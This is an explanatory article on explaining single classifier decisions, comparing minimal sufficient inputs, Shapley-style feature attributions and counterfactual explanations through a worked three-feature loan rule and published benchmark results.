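# Minimal sufficient inputs, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations of a model's decision

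## Three ways to explain one decision

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. An input consists of features, which are separate variables such as a loan applicant's income, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a message. The instance is the particular input whose classification somebody wants to understand. Each possible input can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the decision boundary is the border between points in different classes.

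A global explanation describes how a model treats inputs in general, for example with a small decision tree that roughly imitates it. A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one instance. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM. The designers often ranked the need to understand a particular decision highest, and user questions of that sort came up for every product. Global explanations mattered more to people who check a model's quality or can adjust it. One designer could not imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about how the AI works, but expected doctors to want some confirmation of how it reaches its decisions.

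There are three well-developed ways to explain a single decision. A minimal sufficient input is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any value is removed. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the model's output. A counterfactual explanation is an alternative input, usually close to the instance, for which the model makes a different decision. All three can be correct about the same decision but give a reader quite different ideas of what happened.

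### A loan rule with eight possible applicants

Take a bank that lends if the applicant has a steady income and a clean credit record, or if the applicant has a guarantor, meaning somebody who promises to repay if the applicant does not. Write x1 for steady income, x2 for clean record and x3 for guarantor, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule is then (x1 AND x2) OR x3. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same formula as their example, without the loan. Three yes-or-no features allow eight possible applicants:

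| Steady income (x1) | Clean record (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The instance is an applicant with a steady income, no clean record and no guarantor, coded (1,0,0). The bank refuses her. It would approve her if she had either a clean record (1,1,0) or a guarantor (1,0,1). Without the steady income, she would be at (0,0,0) and still be refused.

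A real lender would more likely use a statistical model trained on past loans, with many more features and a probability as its output. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, point out that a classifier with a threshold, however it works internally, maps every combination of feature values to a yes or a no, and so defines a table like the one above. Their example is a university admissions model with four yes-or-no features, hence 16 rows, and a threshold of 0.50. A student with work experience and good grades, but no pass in the entrance exam and an earlier application on file, gets a probability of 0.9057. A student with everything except the grades gets 0.5642. The university admits both, so their rows in the table have the same output. A feature attribution can divide up the probability, whereas a minimal sufficient input concerns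 only the yes or the no.

For a model this small, the formula is already a complete global explanation, though Boolean logic can break it down a little further, into prime implicants. A prime implicant of a class is a combination of feature values that forces the class, but no longer does if any one value is removed. The bank's rule has two prime implicants for refusal: having neither a guarantor nor a steady income, and having neither a guarantor nor a clean record. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) defines prime implicants for the whole classifier, then gets a local explanation by keeping only those that are true of the instance. The applicant has a steady income, so the only one left is having neither a guarantor nor a clean record.

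A larger model's table is too large to read this way. A grey-scale image of a handwritten digit, a standard test case in the field, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the table would have 2^784 rows.

### The answers and the questions they fit

Here is what the bank could tell the applicant, depending on what she asks.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer |
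|---|---|---|
| Why this decision? | Minimal sufficient input | You have no clean record and no guarantor, and those two facts suffice for a refusal. |
| How much did each feature matter? | Feature attribution | Steady income, clean record and guarantor each have a share in the output, and each share is a number. |
| What would change it? | Counterfactual explanation | With a clean record, or with a guarantor, you would have got the loan. |

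The "and" in the top row is easy to misread. An applicant who hears that she lacks a clean record and a guarantor may conclude that she needs both, when either would be enough. Her steady income appears only in the attribution, where it gets a number because the method compares every feature with a reference input, which can be a single input or a distribution of inputs.

The match between questions and explanations draws on the "question bank" that Liao and colleagues built in 2020. They saw an explanation as an answer to a question, so they surveyed the available methods and wrote down the questions that each could answer. The bank has nine categories, some of which concern the training data or the model's accuracy rather than any one decision. Those that matter for the applicant are "Why", "Why not", "What if", "How to be that" (what has to change for a different prediction) and "How to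 still be this" (what can change without altering the prediction). *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later turned the bank into a guide for product teams. The guide lists counterfactual methods under "How to be that", and features or rules that could guarantee the same prediction under "How to still be this". A minimal sufficient input supplies such features, showing in this case that the refusal stands with or without the applicant's income.

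The guide lists both rules that guarantee the prediction and attributions as answers to "why", as though the two were interchangeable. The bank has no category for how much each feature mattered to one decision. Its question "How does it weigh different features?", which *Information That Matters* (2024) reprints, is about the model in general. A later list, in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), includes a question that fits an attribution: "For a given prediction which features influenced the outcome and how much?" Separating "why" from "how much" is useful because the two questions have different answers for the loan rule.

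The 2020 evidence on how often people ask each question is thin. It comes from one company, and the researchers heard about users' questions from designers rather than from users. "Why" and "why not" ranked high, while the designers mentioned only three user questions of the "what if" or "how to be" kind. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) counted 16 of the bank's 43 questions as relevant to counterfactual inquiries, but this doesn't really conflict with the 2020 finding. The researchers derived the bank in large part from what algorithms could already do, whereas the three questions were ones that designers remembered hearing when few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations.

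Ordinary "why" questions are often counterfactual too. People tend to ask why after a surprise, and then they often mean "why not the thing I expected?" A designer of a tool for managing sales inventory complained to Liao and colleagues about an attribution method that attributed a garment's poor prospects to its boot cut, when she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. In the 2021 work, the team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalization. One of them asked why a patient had this risk, what the main risk factors were, and whether she could adjust the patient's care. So a single user may want more than one kind of explanation at once.

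### Where the methods come from

Minimal sufficient inputs come from logic. Prime implicants are an old notion in the theory of Boolean functions, and Shih and colleagues applied them to classifiers by looking for the smallest subset of features that, once fixed, makes the rest irrelevant. They found such subsets for Bayesian network classifiers, a family of probabilistic models, by first compiling the model into a decision diagram. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, extended the idea to any model that one can write as a set of constraints for automated reasoning software. They treated the task as abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. The prediction is the observation and the instance's feature values are the hypotheses, so a minimal sufficient input is called an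 abductive explanation when it is proved to hold for every possible value of the other features. Feature attribution has one root in cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players. Another is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 and which fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the classifier's behaviour around one instance. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined the two under the name SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a sum of one effect per feature, and that only Shapley values meet three conditions they consider desirable for such a sum. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, credits Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual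 Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with introducing counterfactual explanations into machine learning. Wachter and colleagues also use the example of a refused loan, in which the applicant's income was £30,000 and £45,000 would have secured an offer. They drew on the philosopher David Lewis's idea of the closest possible world, and their motive was partly legal, since a company could give such an explanation without disclosing how its model works.

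### Inputs that nobody has ever submitted

All three methods evaluate the model on inputs other than the instance. Showing that the lack of a clean record and a guarantor is sufficient for refusal requires checking that the application is still refused when the income changes. Finding a counterfactual explanation means altering the instance until the decision changes. Attribution needs altered inputs because it compares the output with and without a feature, and most models cannot accept an input with a missing value. Lundberg and Lee therefore fill in other values and average the results. Ideally, these values come from cases that resemble the instance in the remaining features. The usual shortcut assumes that the features are independent and draws the values without regard to the rest. If the features include age and years of employment, this will eventually produce a 20-year-old who has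 worked for 30 years. For images, LIME replaces a patch with the average of the neighbouring pixels, which produces an artificial image.

A model returns an output even for a combination of feature values that never occurs in real cases, but nobody has reason to trust that output. Developers train the model on real cases and measure its accuracy on other real cases, so neither step checks the output for such a combination.

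The loan rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that people with no income, no clean record and no guarantor never apply, so the bank's files contain no example of (0,0,0). A model trained on those files might reproduce the other seven rows of the table exactly and, by accident, approve the eighth. It would match the rule on every application the bank receives, yet the explanations for the applicant at (1,0,0) would change. Lacking a clean record and a guarantor would no longer suffice for refusal, because someone who lacks both and also has no income gets the loan. The minimal sufficient input would therefore grow to include her steady income. A counterfactual search could return the result that she would have been approved without the income. An attribution that averages over all eight rows would also change.

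How much an error affects the explanations depends on which row is wrong. Suppose the untested combinations are the two in which somebody without a steady income has a guarantor, and the trained model refuses both. The minimal sufficient input for (1,0,0) and the two single changes that would secure approval stay the same, because they don't depend on those rows. The attribution shares change, because they are averaged over all eight rows.

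Research on adversarial examples gives some reason to think that the problem isn't confined to invented tables. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model misclassify it, and Freiesleben notes that the same optimization problem can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. In his loan example, an applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Researchers disagree about why such inputs exist. One theory he reviews is that they lie in regions of low probability that neither training nor test data reach, and another is that they lie just outside the distribution of real data, near the decision boundary. If either is right, a search for a small change that flips the decision is liable to end up where the model is least reliable. A rival theory is that the model uses real patterns in the data that people do not use. In that case, the odd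 counterfactual explanation would be accurate about the model, even if it were useless to the applicant.

One response is to tell the method which combinations cannot occur. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several attempts to add such constraints, some of which extract them from data. In the altered loan model, ruling out (0,0,0) restores the original minimal sufficient input and removes the advice to give up a steady income. But a combination missing from the data may only be rare, and the next applicant may have it. The explanation's guarantee would not cover that applicant, so it is weaker than it looks. Whether to rule out combinations also depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer looking for faults would want to know that the model lends to people with no income, no clean record and no guarantor, even if none has yet applied.

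## Finding the smallest set of inputs that secures a decision

An abductive explanation comes with a proof, so its definition has to be exact. Let v be the instance and c the class that the model assigns to it. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if the following holds for every possible input x:

If x has the same value as v on every feature in S, then the model assigns x to class c.

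A sufficient set S is an abductive explanation if no proper subset of S is sufficient. For the applicant at (1,0,0), {record, guarantor} is an abductive explanation, because the bank refuses her with or without a steady income and neither feature is sufficient alone. The set of all three features is also sufficient, but trivially, because no other input matches hers on all three.

"Smallest" can mean two things here. Suppose the bank approves another applicant, who has a steady income, a clean record and a guarantor (1,1,1). Her guarantor alone secures the approval, and so do her income and record together. Both sets are subset-minimal, because each needs all its features to secure the approval, but only {guarantor} has the smallest possible size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls the first property "minimal" and the second "minimum". Most methods guarantee only a minimal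 set, which usually takes much less computation to find.

### Freeing one feature at a time

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) points out that a program can check whether a sufficient set S is minimal by testing only the sets that leave out one feature of S. This works because fixing an extra feature can never break a guarantee, since it only narrows the range of inputs that the guarantee has to cover. So if some smaller set inside S were sufficient, S would also stay sufficient after losing some single feature. A set of 30 features therefore needs only 30 tests, whereas testing every subset would take more than a billion.

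The deletion algorithm relies on this. It starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value and frees them one at a time. After each step, a solver looks for an input that agrees with the instance on the features still fixed but gets a different decision. If no such input exists, the feature stays free. If the solver finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. For the refused applicant, the run looks like this:

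| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Can the bank approve? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | no clean record, no guarantor | No | Income stays free |
| Clean record | no guarantor | Yes, at (1,1,0) | The algorithm fixes the record again |
| Guarantor | no clean record | Yes, at (1,0,1) | The algorithm fixes the guarantor again |

The features {record, guarantor} remain fixed. A single pass is enough because, if freeing a feature could change the decision while many others were fixed, freeing it can still change the decision when fewer are fixed.

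This applicant has only one abductive explanation, so every order leads to it. The approved applicant at (1,1,1) has two, and the order determines which one the algorithm returns. If it frees her income first, the guarantor still secures the loan, so it can free her record too and returns {guarantor}. If it frees the guarantor first, her income and record still secure the loan, but it can't then free either of them, so it returns {income, record}. This set is subset-minimal but twice the smallest size. Further deletion can't turn it into {guarantor}, because the two sets share no inputs.

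Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model outputs yes if at least two of three features are present. When all three are present, each pair is an abductive explanation, and the algorithm leaves out whichever feature it frees first. Freeing the unimportant features first would be sensible but circular, as Boumazouza and colleagues note, since the purpose of the explanation was to find out which features are important.

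It also means that an abductive explanation can be correct and still mislead. If a regulator wants to know whether a lender's model ever relies on an applicant's sex, an explanation without that feature doesn't answer the question, because another explanation of the same decision may contain it. A lender that chooses the order has some control over which explanation the regulator sees. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish a necessary feature, which occurs in every abductive explanation of the decision, from a relevant one, which occurs in at least one. Necessity is easy to test by freeing that one feature, keeping all the others fixed, and checking whether the decision can change. For the refused applicant, both the record and the guarantor are necessary. For the applicant with everything, all three features are relevant and none is necessary. Testing relevance is much harder in general,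 because the feature may occur in only one of very many explanations. Huang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for some models on which the basic sufficiency check is easy, which means, roughly, that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

### Asking a solver whether the decision can change

With eight possible applicants, we can read the answers off the table. But a model with continuous features has infinitely many possible inputs, so the algorithm needs a solver, which is software that can check all of them at once. The solver takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. Here the constraints describe the model's calculation, the fixed feature values and the requirement that the output be a different class. Any solution is a counterexample, such as (1,1,0) in the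 run above, while a proof that none exists guarantees that the fixed features secure the decision.

How long this takes depends on the kind of model. The loan rule allows a shortcut because it is monotonic, meaning that a better value on any feature never turns an approval into a refusal. To check whether a refusal is secure, a program only has to set every free feature to 1 and run the rule once. If the bank still refuses, it would refuse for every other combination too. Decision trees are also easy to check, because a program can go through the branches that end in a different class and confirm that each conflicts with at least one of the fixed values. Huang and colleagues list monotonic models, decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among those for which the sufficiency check takes polynomial time.

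Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks have no such general shortcut, and each needs its own translation into constraints. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. A SAT solver, which decides whether a formula of yes-or-no variables can be true, can handle the vote because it is a matter of counting. In boosted trees, each tree adds a numerical score to a class, and the class with the highest total wins. These scores call for MaxSAT, in which some constraints are compulsory and others have weights, and the solver tries to maximize the total weight of the constraints it satisfies. Ignatiev and colleagues encode the tree structure as compulsory constraints and use the scores as weights.

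For neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, which combines linear equations and inequalities with variables restricted to whole numbers. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. One yes-or-no variable per unit records which of the two happens, and everything else in the network is then linear. The problem gets harder as the network grows, because the number of combinations doubles with every unit. A network with 24 hidden units, the size they use, has almost 17 million combinations, although a good solver can rule out most of them without trying them.

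Finding a smallest-size set is a different problem, because the one-at-a-time test no longer helps. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) treats the two problems separately for decision trees, decision sets (unordered lists of if-then rules) and decision lists (ordered ones). Most of the explanation problems it studies are NP-hard in general, even though people often call these models interpretable because anybody can read them. Some of the problems are harder for decision sets than for decision trees. Efficient algorithms exist when certain quantities are small, such as the size of the explanation or the number of rules.

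The deletion algorithm is fast on models of modest size. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features each (27 on average). On each dataset they trained a boosted-tree model with 50 trees per class and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. For the trees, an abductive explanation had 9.0 features on average (median 8) and took 1.5 seconds. For the networks, it had 19.7 features on average (median 15) and took about a quarter of a second. Every run finished within the five-minute limit.

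The explanations differ in size even though the datasets and instances were the same, plausibly because a shallow tree tests only a few features on the way to a leaf. Every input to the network contributes to its output, so many small contributions together can overturn the decision. Twenty conditions is a lot to tell a loan applicant. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, regard size as one of the main limitations of exact explanations, which are often too long for a person to take in.

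### Image classifiers

Images have more features, and each query takes more computation, so methods for images usually weaken the guarantee. They let each free pixel move only slightly from its original brightness, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of taking any value. The explanation then shows which pixels must stay fixed for the decision to survive small changes to all the others. This makes the guarantee apply to images that look much like the original, whereas unrestricted pixels would mostly produce noise. But the fixed pixels are no longer sufficient in the full sense, because the explanation doesn't rule out a different decision if someone paints over the free pixels.

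VeriX+, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an exact method of this sort. It uses Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, and reduces the number of queries by testing pixels in batches. It splits the remaining pixels in half, tests whether it can free one half at once, and splits again if it can't. The order in which it tests the pixels still affects the size of the resulting set.

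Two features can each be safe to free alone but not together. The bank would still approve the applicant at (1,1,1) if she lacked only the guarantor or only the income, but it refuses an applicant who lacks both, at (0,1,0). A program that tests these two features separately and then frees both would wrongly conclude that the remaining input secures the approval.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids this problem with approximate bounds. For each rival class, it calculates a linear upper bound on the rival's lead over the predicted class. Because the bound is linear in the pixels, each free pixel adds its own worst case to the total. FAME can therefore free a whole batch of pixels at once, as long as the total keeps every rival behind the predicted class. Each rival sets a limit on the total, and each free pixel uses up part of that limit. Suppose the limits for two rivals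 are 10 and 20. A pixel that uses 2 of the first and 8 of the second takes up at most 40% of either limit, while one that uses 3 of each takes up at most 30%, so FAME chooses the second pixel first. On average, this rule of thumb came within nine features of the best possible result for a single round, and it ran about ten times as fast.

The bounds are conservative, and they get looser as more pixels vary at once. FAME therefore first calculates them on the assumption that only a limited number of pixels will change, removes the pixels it can from the set, and recalculates. The resulting set is always sufficient within the allowed disturbances, but it may not be minimal, because a loose bound can fail to show that a pixel is unnecessary. A final run of VeriX+ can remove any such pixels.

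Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. They used up to 100 images from each dataset and left out those where small disturbances couldn't change the decision. The table gives the average number of features in the set and the average time per image.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
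| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME is faster in every row, by a factor of 25 in the last. Its sets are smaller in three of the four rows but larger for the fully connected traffic-sign network, so the paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations is a bit too strong. The networks are also small, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each.

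The largest network in the paper is a compact residual network that classifies photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. On average, a single round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, whereas the repeated version freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. Boumazouza and colleagues also report that the complete procedure freed an average of 241 pixels across all the images. By either of the latter two figures, the average explanation contains more than half of the photograph's pixels. Such an explanation may help an engineer judge how fragile the network is, but it does little to show why the network classifies a photograph as a frog.

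*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the same bottleneck. Its algorithm switches between testing features in batches and one by one, and reuses information from earlier queries. Its explanations are minimal only relative to what the verifier can prove, so a feature may stay in the set because of the verifier's limits rather than the network's behaviour. The same is true of FAME's sets.

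### Settling for a high probability

Another way to get shorter explanations is to allow exceptions. The precision of a set of fixed values is the probability that an input with those values gets the same decision as the instance. An abductive explanation has a precision of 1, while a probabilistic explanation only has to reach a chosen threshold.

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2018, two years after LIME, are the best-known explanations of this kind. An anchor is a rule, such as "no guarantor", that is true of the instance and reaches the threshold with high confidence. Among the rules that do, the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. If all eight applicants are equally likely, the possible rules for the refusal at (1,0,0) have these values:

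| Fixed values | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 | 1 |
| steady income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| no clean record | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| steady income, no clean record | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| steady income, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| no clean record, no guarantor | 1 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

With any threshold above 0.75, the only minimal answer is the pair of no clean record and no guarantor. At 0.75 or a little below, "no guarantor" is enough and covers twice as many applicants. At 0.5, "no clean record" is also enough on its own. At 3/8 or less, no reason is needed, because the bank refuses 3/8 of all applicants. A bank with a threshold of 0.75 and a bank with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore give this applicant different explanations for the same refusal under the same rule, and only the second bank's explanation would mention her record.

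The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule and adds conditions. It estimates a candidate rule's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy the rule and running the model on each, so it aims to use as few samples as possible. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on the poor ones. The search uses most of its samples on candidates that could still be the best. It keeps several leading candidates for the next round because the best single condition may not lead to the best pair. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on models that are far too large for a solver. However, its results hold only with high probability and only for the distribution from which it samples.

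That distribution can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose that 80% of the bank's applicants have a steady income and 80% have a clean record, independently of each other. Then 64% of those without a guarantor get the loan, so "no guarantor" has a precision of only 0.36 for refusal. If both figures are 20% instead, its precision is 0.96, enough to meet a threshold of 0.95 and count as the full explanation, even though the bank's rule is the same. A guarantee over all possible inputs doesn't depend on who applies, which is the main argument for the exact version.

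Izza and colleagues take a logic-based approach. They start with the features of an abductive explanation, or with all features, and delete features one at a time as long as the precision stays above the threshold. Deletion is less reliable here because fixing an extra feature can lower the precision. In the table, "no guarantor" has a precision of 3/4, but adding the applicant's steady income lowers it to 1/2, since people with an income are more likely to be approved. A set may therefore contain a much smaller sufficient set that no series of single deletions can reach. Izza and colleagues look for locally minimal sets, from which no single feature can be removed without the precision falling below the threshold, and do not check every subset.

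Even that can go wrong with a single pass. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the algorithm starts from all three features, trying to remove the record first, then the guarantor, then the income. Without the record the precision falls to 1/2, so the record stays, and the guarantor stays for the same reason. The income can be removed. The pass ends with {record, guarantor}, although the record could now be removed too, because "no guarantor" alone has a precision of 3/4. A second pass would remove it. Starting from the abductive explanation, as Izza and colleagues suggest, would also avoid the problem, because the income is then absent from the beginning. In practice, the sets seem to be only slightly larger than necessary. On eight datasets with decision trees, their sets were within about 0.2 features, on average, of the smallest sets.

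Calculating the precision exactly means counting inputs, which is infeasible for large models. One alternative is an approximate counter with a proven error bound. The other is plain random sampling. To be within ε of the true precision, except with probability δ, it takes at least

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 that is 738, however many features the model has. For ε = 0.01 it is more than 18,000. Sampling is therefore cheap when a rough estimate will do, and Izza and colleagues turn to the counter when they want a threshold of 0.99.

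Explanations often become much smaller. For random forests with a threshold of 0.95, they shrank from an average of 12.3 features to 3.2 on a German credit dataset with 21 features, with a mean precision of 0.97. On a dataset of radar signals, they shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9. They hardly changed on a parity dataset, where the task is to tell whether the number of 1 bits is odd or even, going from 6.8 features to 6.4. A single unknown bit makes the prediction there no better than chance, so almost no feature can be dropped. For simplified neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.99, explanations of 0 against 8 shrank from 29 pixels to 10, but the average time rose from half a second to almost six minutes, and 11 of 100 runs did not finish.

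For the credit data, giving up about 3% of precision reduced a list of 12 conditions to three. Most applicants would probably prefer the short list, but someone refused on the basis of those three conditions may still want to know whether she is one of the exceptions, and she can't learn that from the short list.

The 3% may also not hold for real applicants, because Izza and colleagues give every combination of feature values the same weight, including combinations that no applicant will ever have. If impossible combinations make up most of the count, the precision for real applicants could be higher or lower than 0.97. Exact explanations can err only by including too many features, because they also rule out counterexamples that cannot occur. Suppose nobody is willing to act as guarantor for a person without a clean record. Then (0,0,1) and (1,0,1) never occur, and the lack of a clean record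 is enough by itself for a refusal. An algorithm that takes this restriction into account returns {record}, which is sufficient only as long as guarantors behave this way. An algorithm that doesn't returns {record, guarantor}.

### Masking everything else

A still simpler approach replaces the remaining features with one neutral value and checks whether the decision holds. Carter, Mueller, Jain and Gifford did this in 2019 and called the resulting sets sufficient input subsets. Their procedure masks every feature, one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss leaves the model's confidence highest. The features masked last are the most useful to the model, so the procedure then restores features in reverse order until the confidence passes a threshold. Repeating this on the features left over can produce several separate subsets for one decision, which partly answers the complaint that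 a single explanation hides the others. The method also works on text, where it masks words.

Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced a similar idea, pertinent positives, in 2018. A pertinent positive is a small part of what is present in the input, such as some of the ink strokes in a handwritten digit, that would get the same classification against an empty background. An optimization procedure searches for this part, penalizing candidates for being large and, optionally, for looking unlike real data. Dhurandhar and colleagues combine pertinent positives with pertinent negatives, features whose absence the classification depends on.

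Both methods test sufficiency against a single background, and the choice of background can decide the result. If the neutral value is 0, masking all three of the refused applicant's features gives (0,0,0), which the bank also refuses, so the empty set is sufficient and the explanation is empty. If the neutral value is 1, the masked application is (1,1,1), which the bank approves, and both the missing record and the missing guarantor must be restored before the bank refuses. This is the exact answer because the rule is monotonic and a row of ones is the worst case for a refusal. Few real models have such a simple worst case. The empty result also shows why Dhurandhar and colleagues need pertinent negatives, since this refusal depends entirely on what the applicant lacks and no selection of what she has could explain it.

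In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain, Mueller and Gifford found that image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, stayed confident after 95% of the pixels had been masked. People could not recognize anything in the remaining 5%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, pixels near the border could be enough for a confident prediction.

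Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the small pixel subsets alone, and these reached high accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. The scattered pixels therefore contained real statistical information about the class, at least within the benchmark. This result addresses the usual doubt about testing a model on mostly blank images, which are unlike any real case. In that sense the explanations were right about the networks, even though they looked meaningless. Randomly dropping parts of the input during training reduced the networks' reliance on such small subsets, as did averaging over several networks. The experiments used convolutional networks of that period, so the exact percentages may not carry over to later models.

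In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sufficient sets of concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", instead of pixels, which they argue often lack conceptual meaning. They represent each concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. They find these directions using the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and a learned mapping between CLIP's internal space and the classifier's. They then erase concepts from an image's representation and check whether the prediction stays the same.

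"Harbour" was sufficient by itself for some correctly classified photographs of ships, and "forest" was for some of deer. This looks like the same weakness that Carter and colleagues found at the borders of images, since the network can classify the image from the surroundings alone. But a person can read this explanation quickly and decide whether the weakness is a concern. Canizales and colleagues also count how often each explanation occurs across a group of images, and report that a few short ones account for most of them.

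The proof that these sets are sufficient is weaker than the proof for an abductive explanation of the loan rule. Each set is sufficient only with respect to the concepts on the researchers' list, and erasing one concept may disturb others. To avoid testing every combination, Canizales and colleagues also assume that restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original prediction. Erasing everything outside the set is then the worst case, so a single run of the network shows whether the set is sufficient, much as a row of ones does for the loan rule. Anyone can check this assumption for the loan rule in the table, whereas the support for it in the vision models comes from experiments.

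## Dividing a model's output into shares for each feature

A minimal sufficient input only separates the features that secure a decision from the rest. Attribution methods grade every feature, and most choose the numbers so that they add up to a meaningful total. Let f(x) be the model's output for the instance and f(r) its output for a reference input r. With d features, an attribution is additive if its shares φ satisfy

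φ1 + φ2 + … + φd = f(x) − f(r).

If the reference is a distribution, the average output over it replaces f(r). The requirement has several names, and "completeness" is the most descriptive.

If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and treat all eight possible applicants as equally likely references, the loan rule's average output is 0.625, because the bank approves five of the eight. The output for the refused applicant at (1,0,0) is 0, so her three shares must sum to −0.625. Many splits meet this requirement, including assigning the whole −0.625 to the missing guarantor or a third of it to each feature.

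### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to make such divisions. Suppose somebody learns the applicant's features one at a time and estimates the model's output after each. The estimate starts at 0.625 and ends at 0. Each feature raises or lowers it by an amount that depends on what the person already knows. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

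A coalition S is the set of features already known, and v(S) is the estimate at that point. The formula is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain feature i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S precede i in a random order. With three features it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

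| Known about the applicant | Average output v(S) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5/8 |
| steady income | 3/4 |
| no clean record | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 1/4 |
| steady income, no clean record | 1/2 |
| steady income, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| no clean record, no guarantor | 0 |
| all three | 0 |

Each value is 1 minus the precision that an anchor with the same conditions would have. An anchor search looks for one good row in this table, whereas the Shapley formula uses all of them:

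| Feature | Learned first | Learned second | Learned last | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | +1/8 | 0 after the record, +1/4 after the guarantor | 0 | +1/12 |
| No clean record | −1/8 | −1/4 after the income, −1/4 after the guarantor | −1/2 | −7/24 |
| No guarantor | −3/8 | −1/4 after the income, −1/2 after the record | −1/2 | −5/12 |

The shares sum to −15/24, or −0.625. The missing guarantor has the largest share because a guarantor alone is enough for approval, while a clean record also needs an income. Her income has a positive share because it raises the estimate as long as her record is unknown. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, would count it as a flaw in the choice of v that her income gets a share even though the abductive explanation leaves it out.

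The case for averaging over orders rests on four axioms. The shares must be complete. Two features that contribute equally to every coalition must get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never changes the value of any coalition must get zero (dummy). If one table of values is the sum of two others, its shares must be the sums of theirs (linearity). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch why only Shapley values satisfy all four. They start with a simple table in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every feature in some set T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never matter, so they get zero, and the features inside T are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally. Any other table is a weighted sum of such tables, so linearity fixes its shares too.

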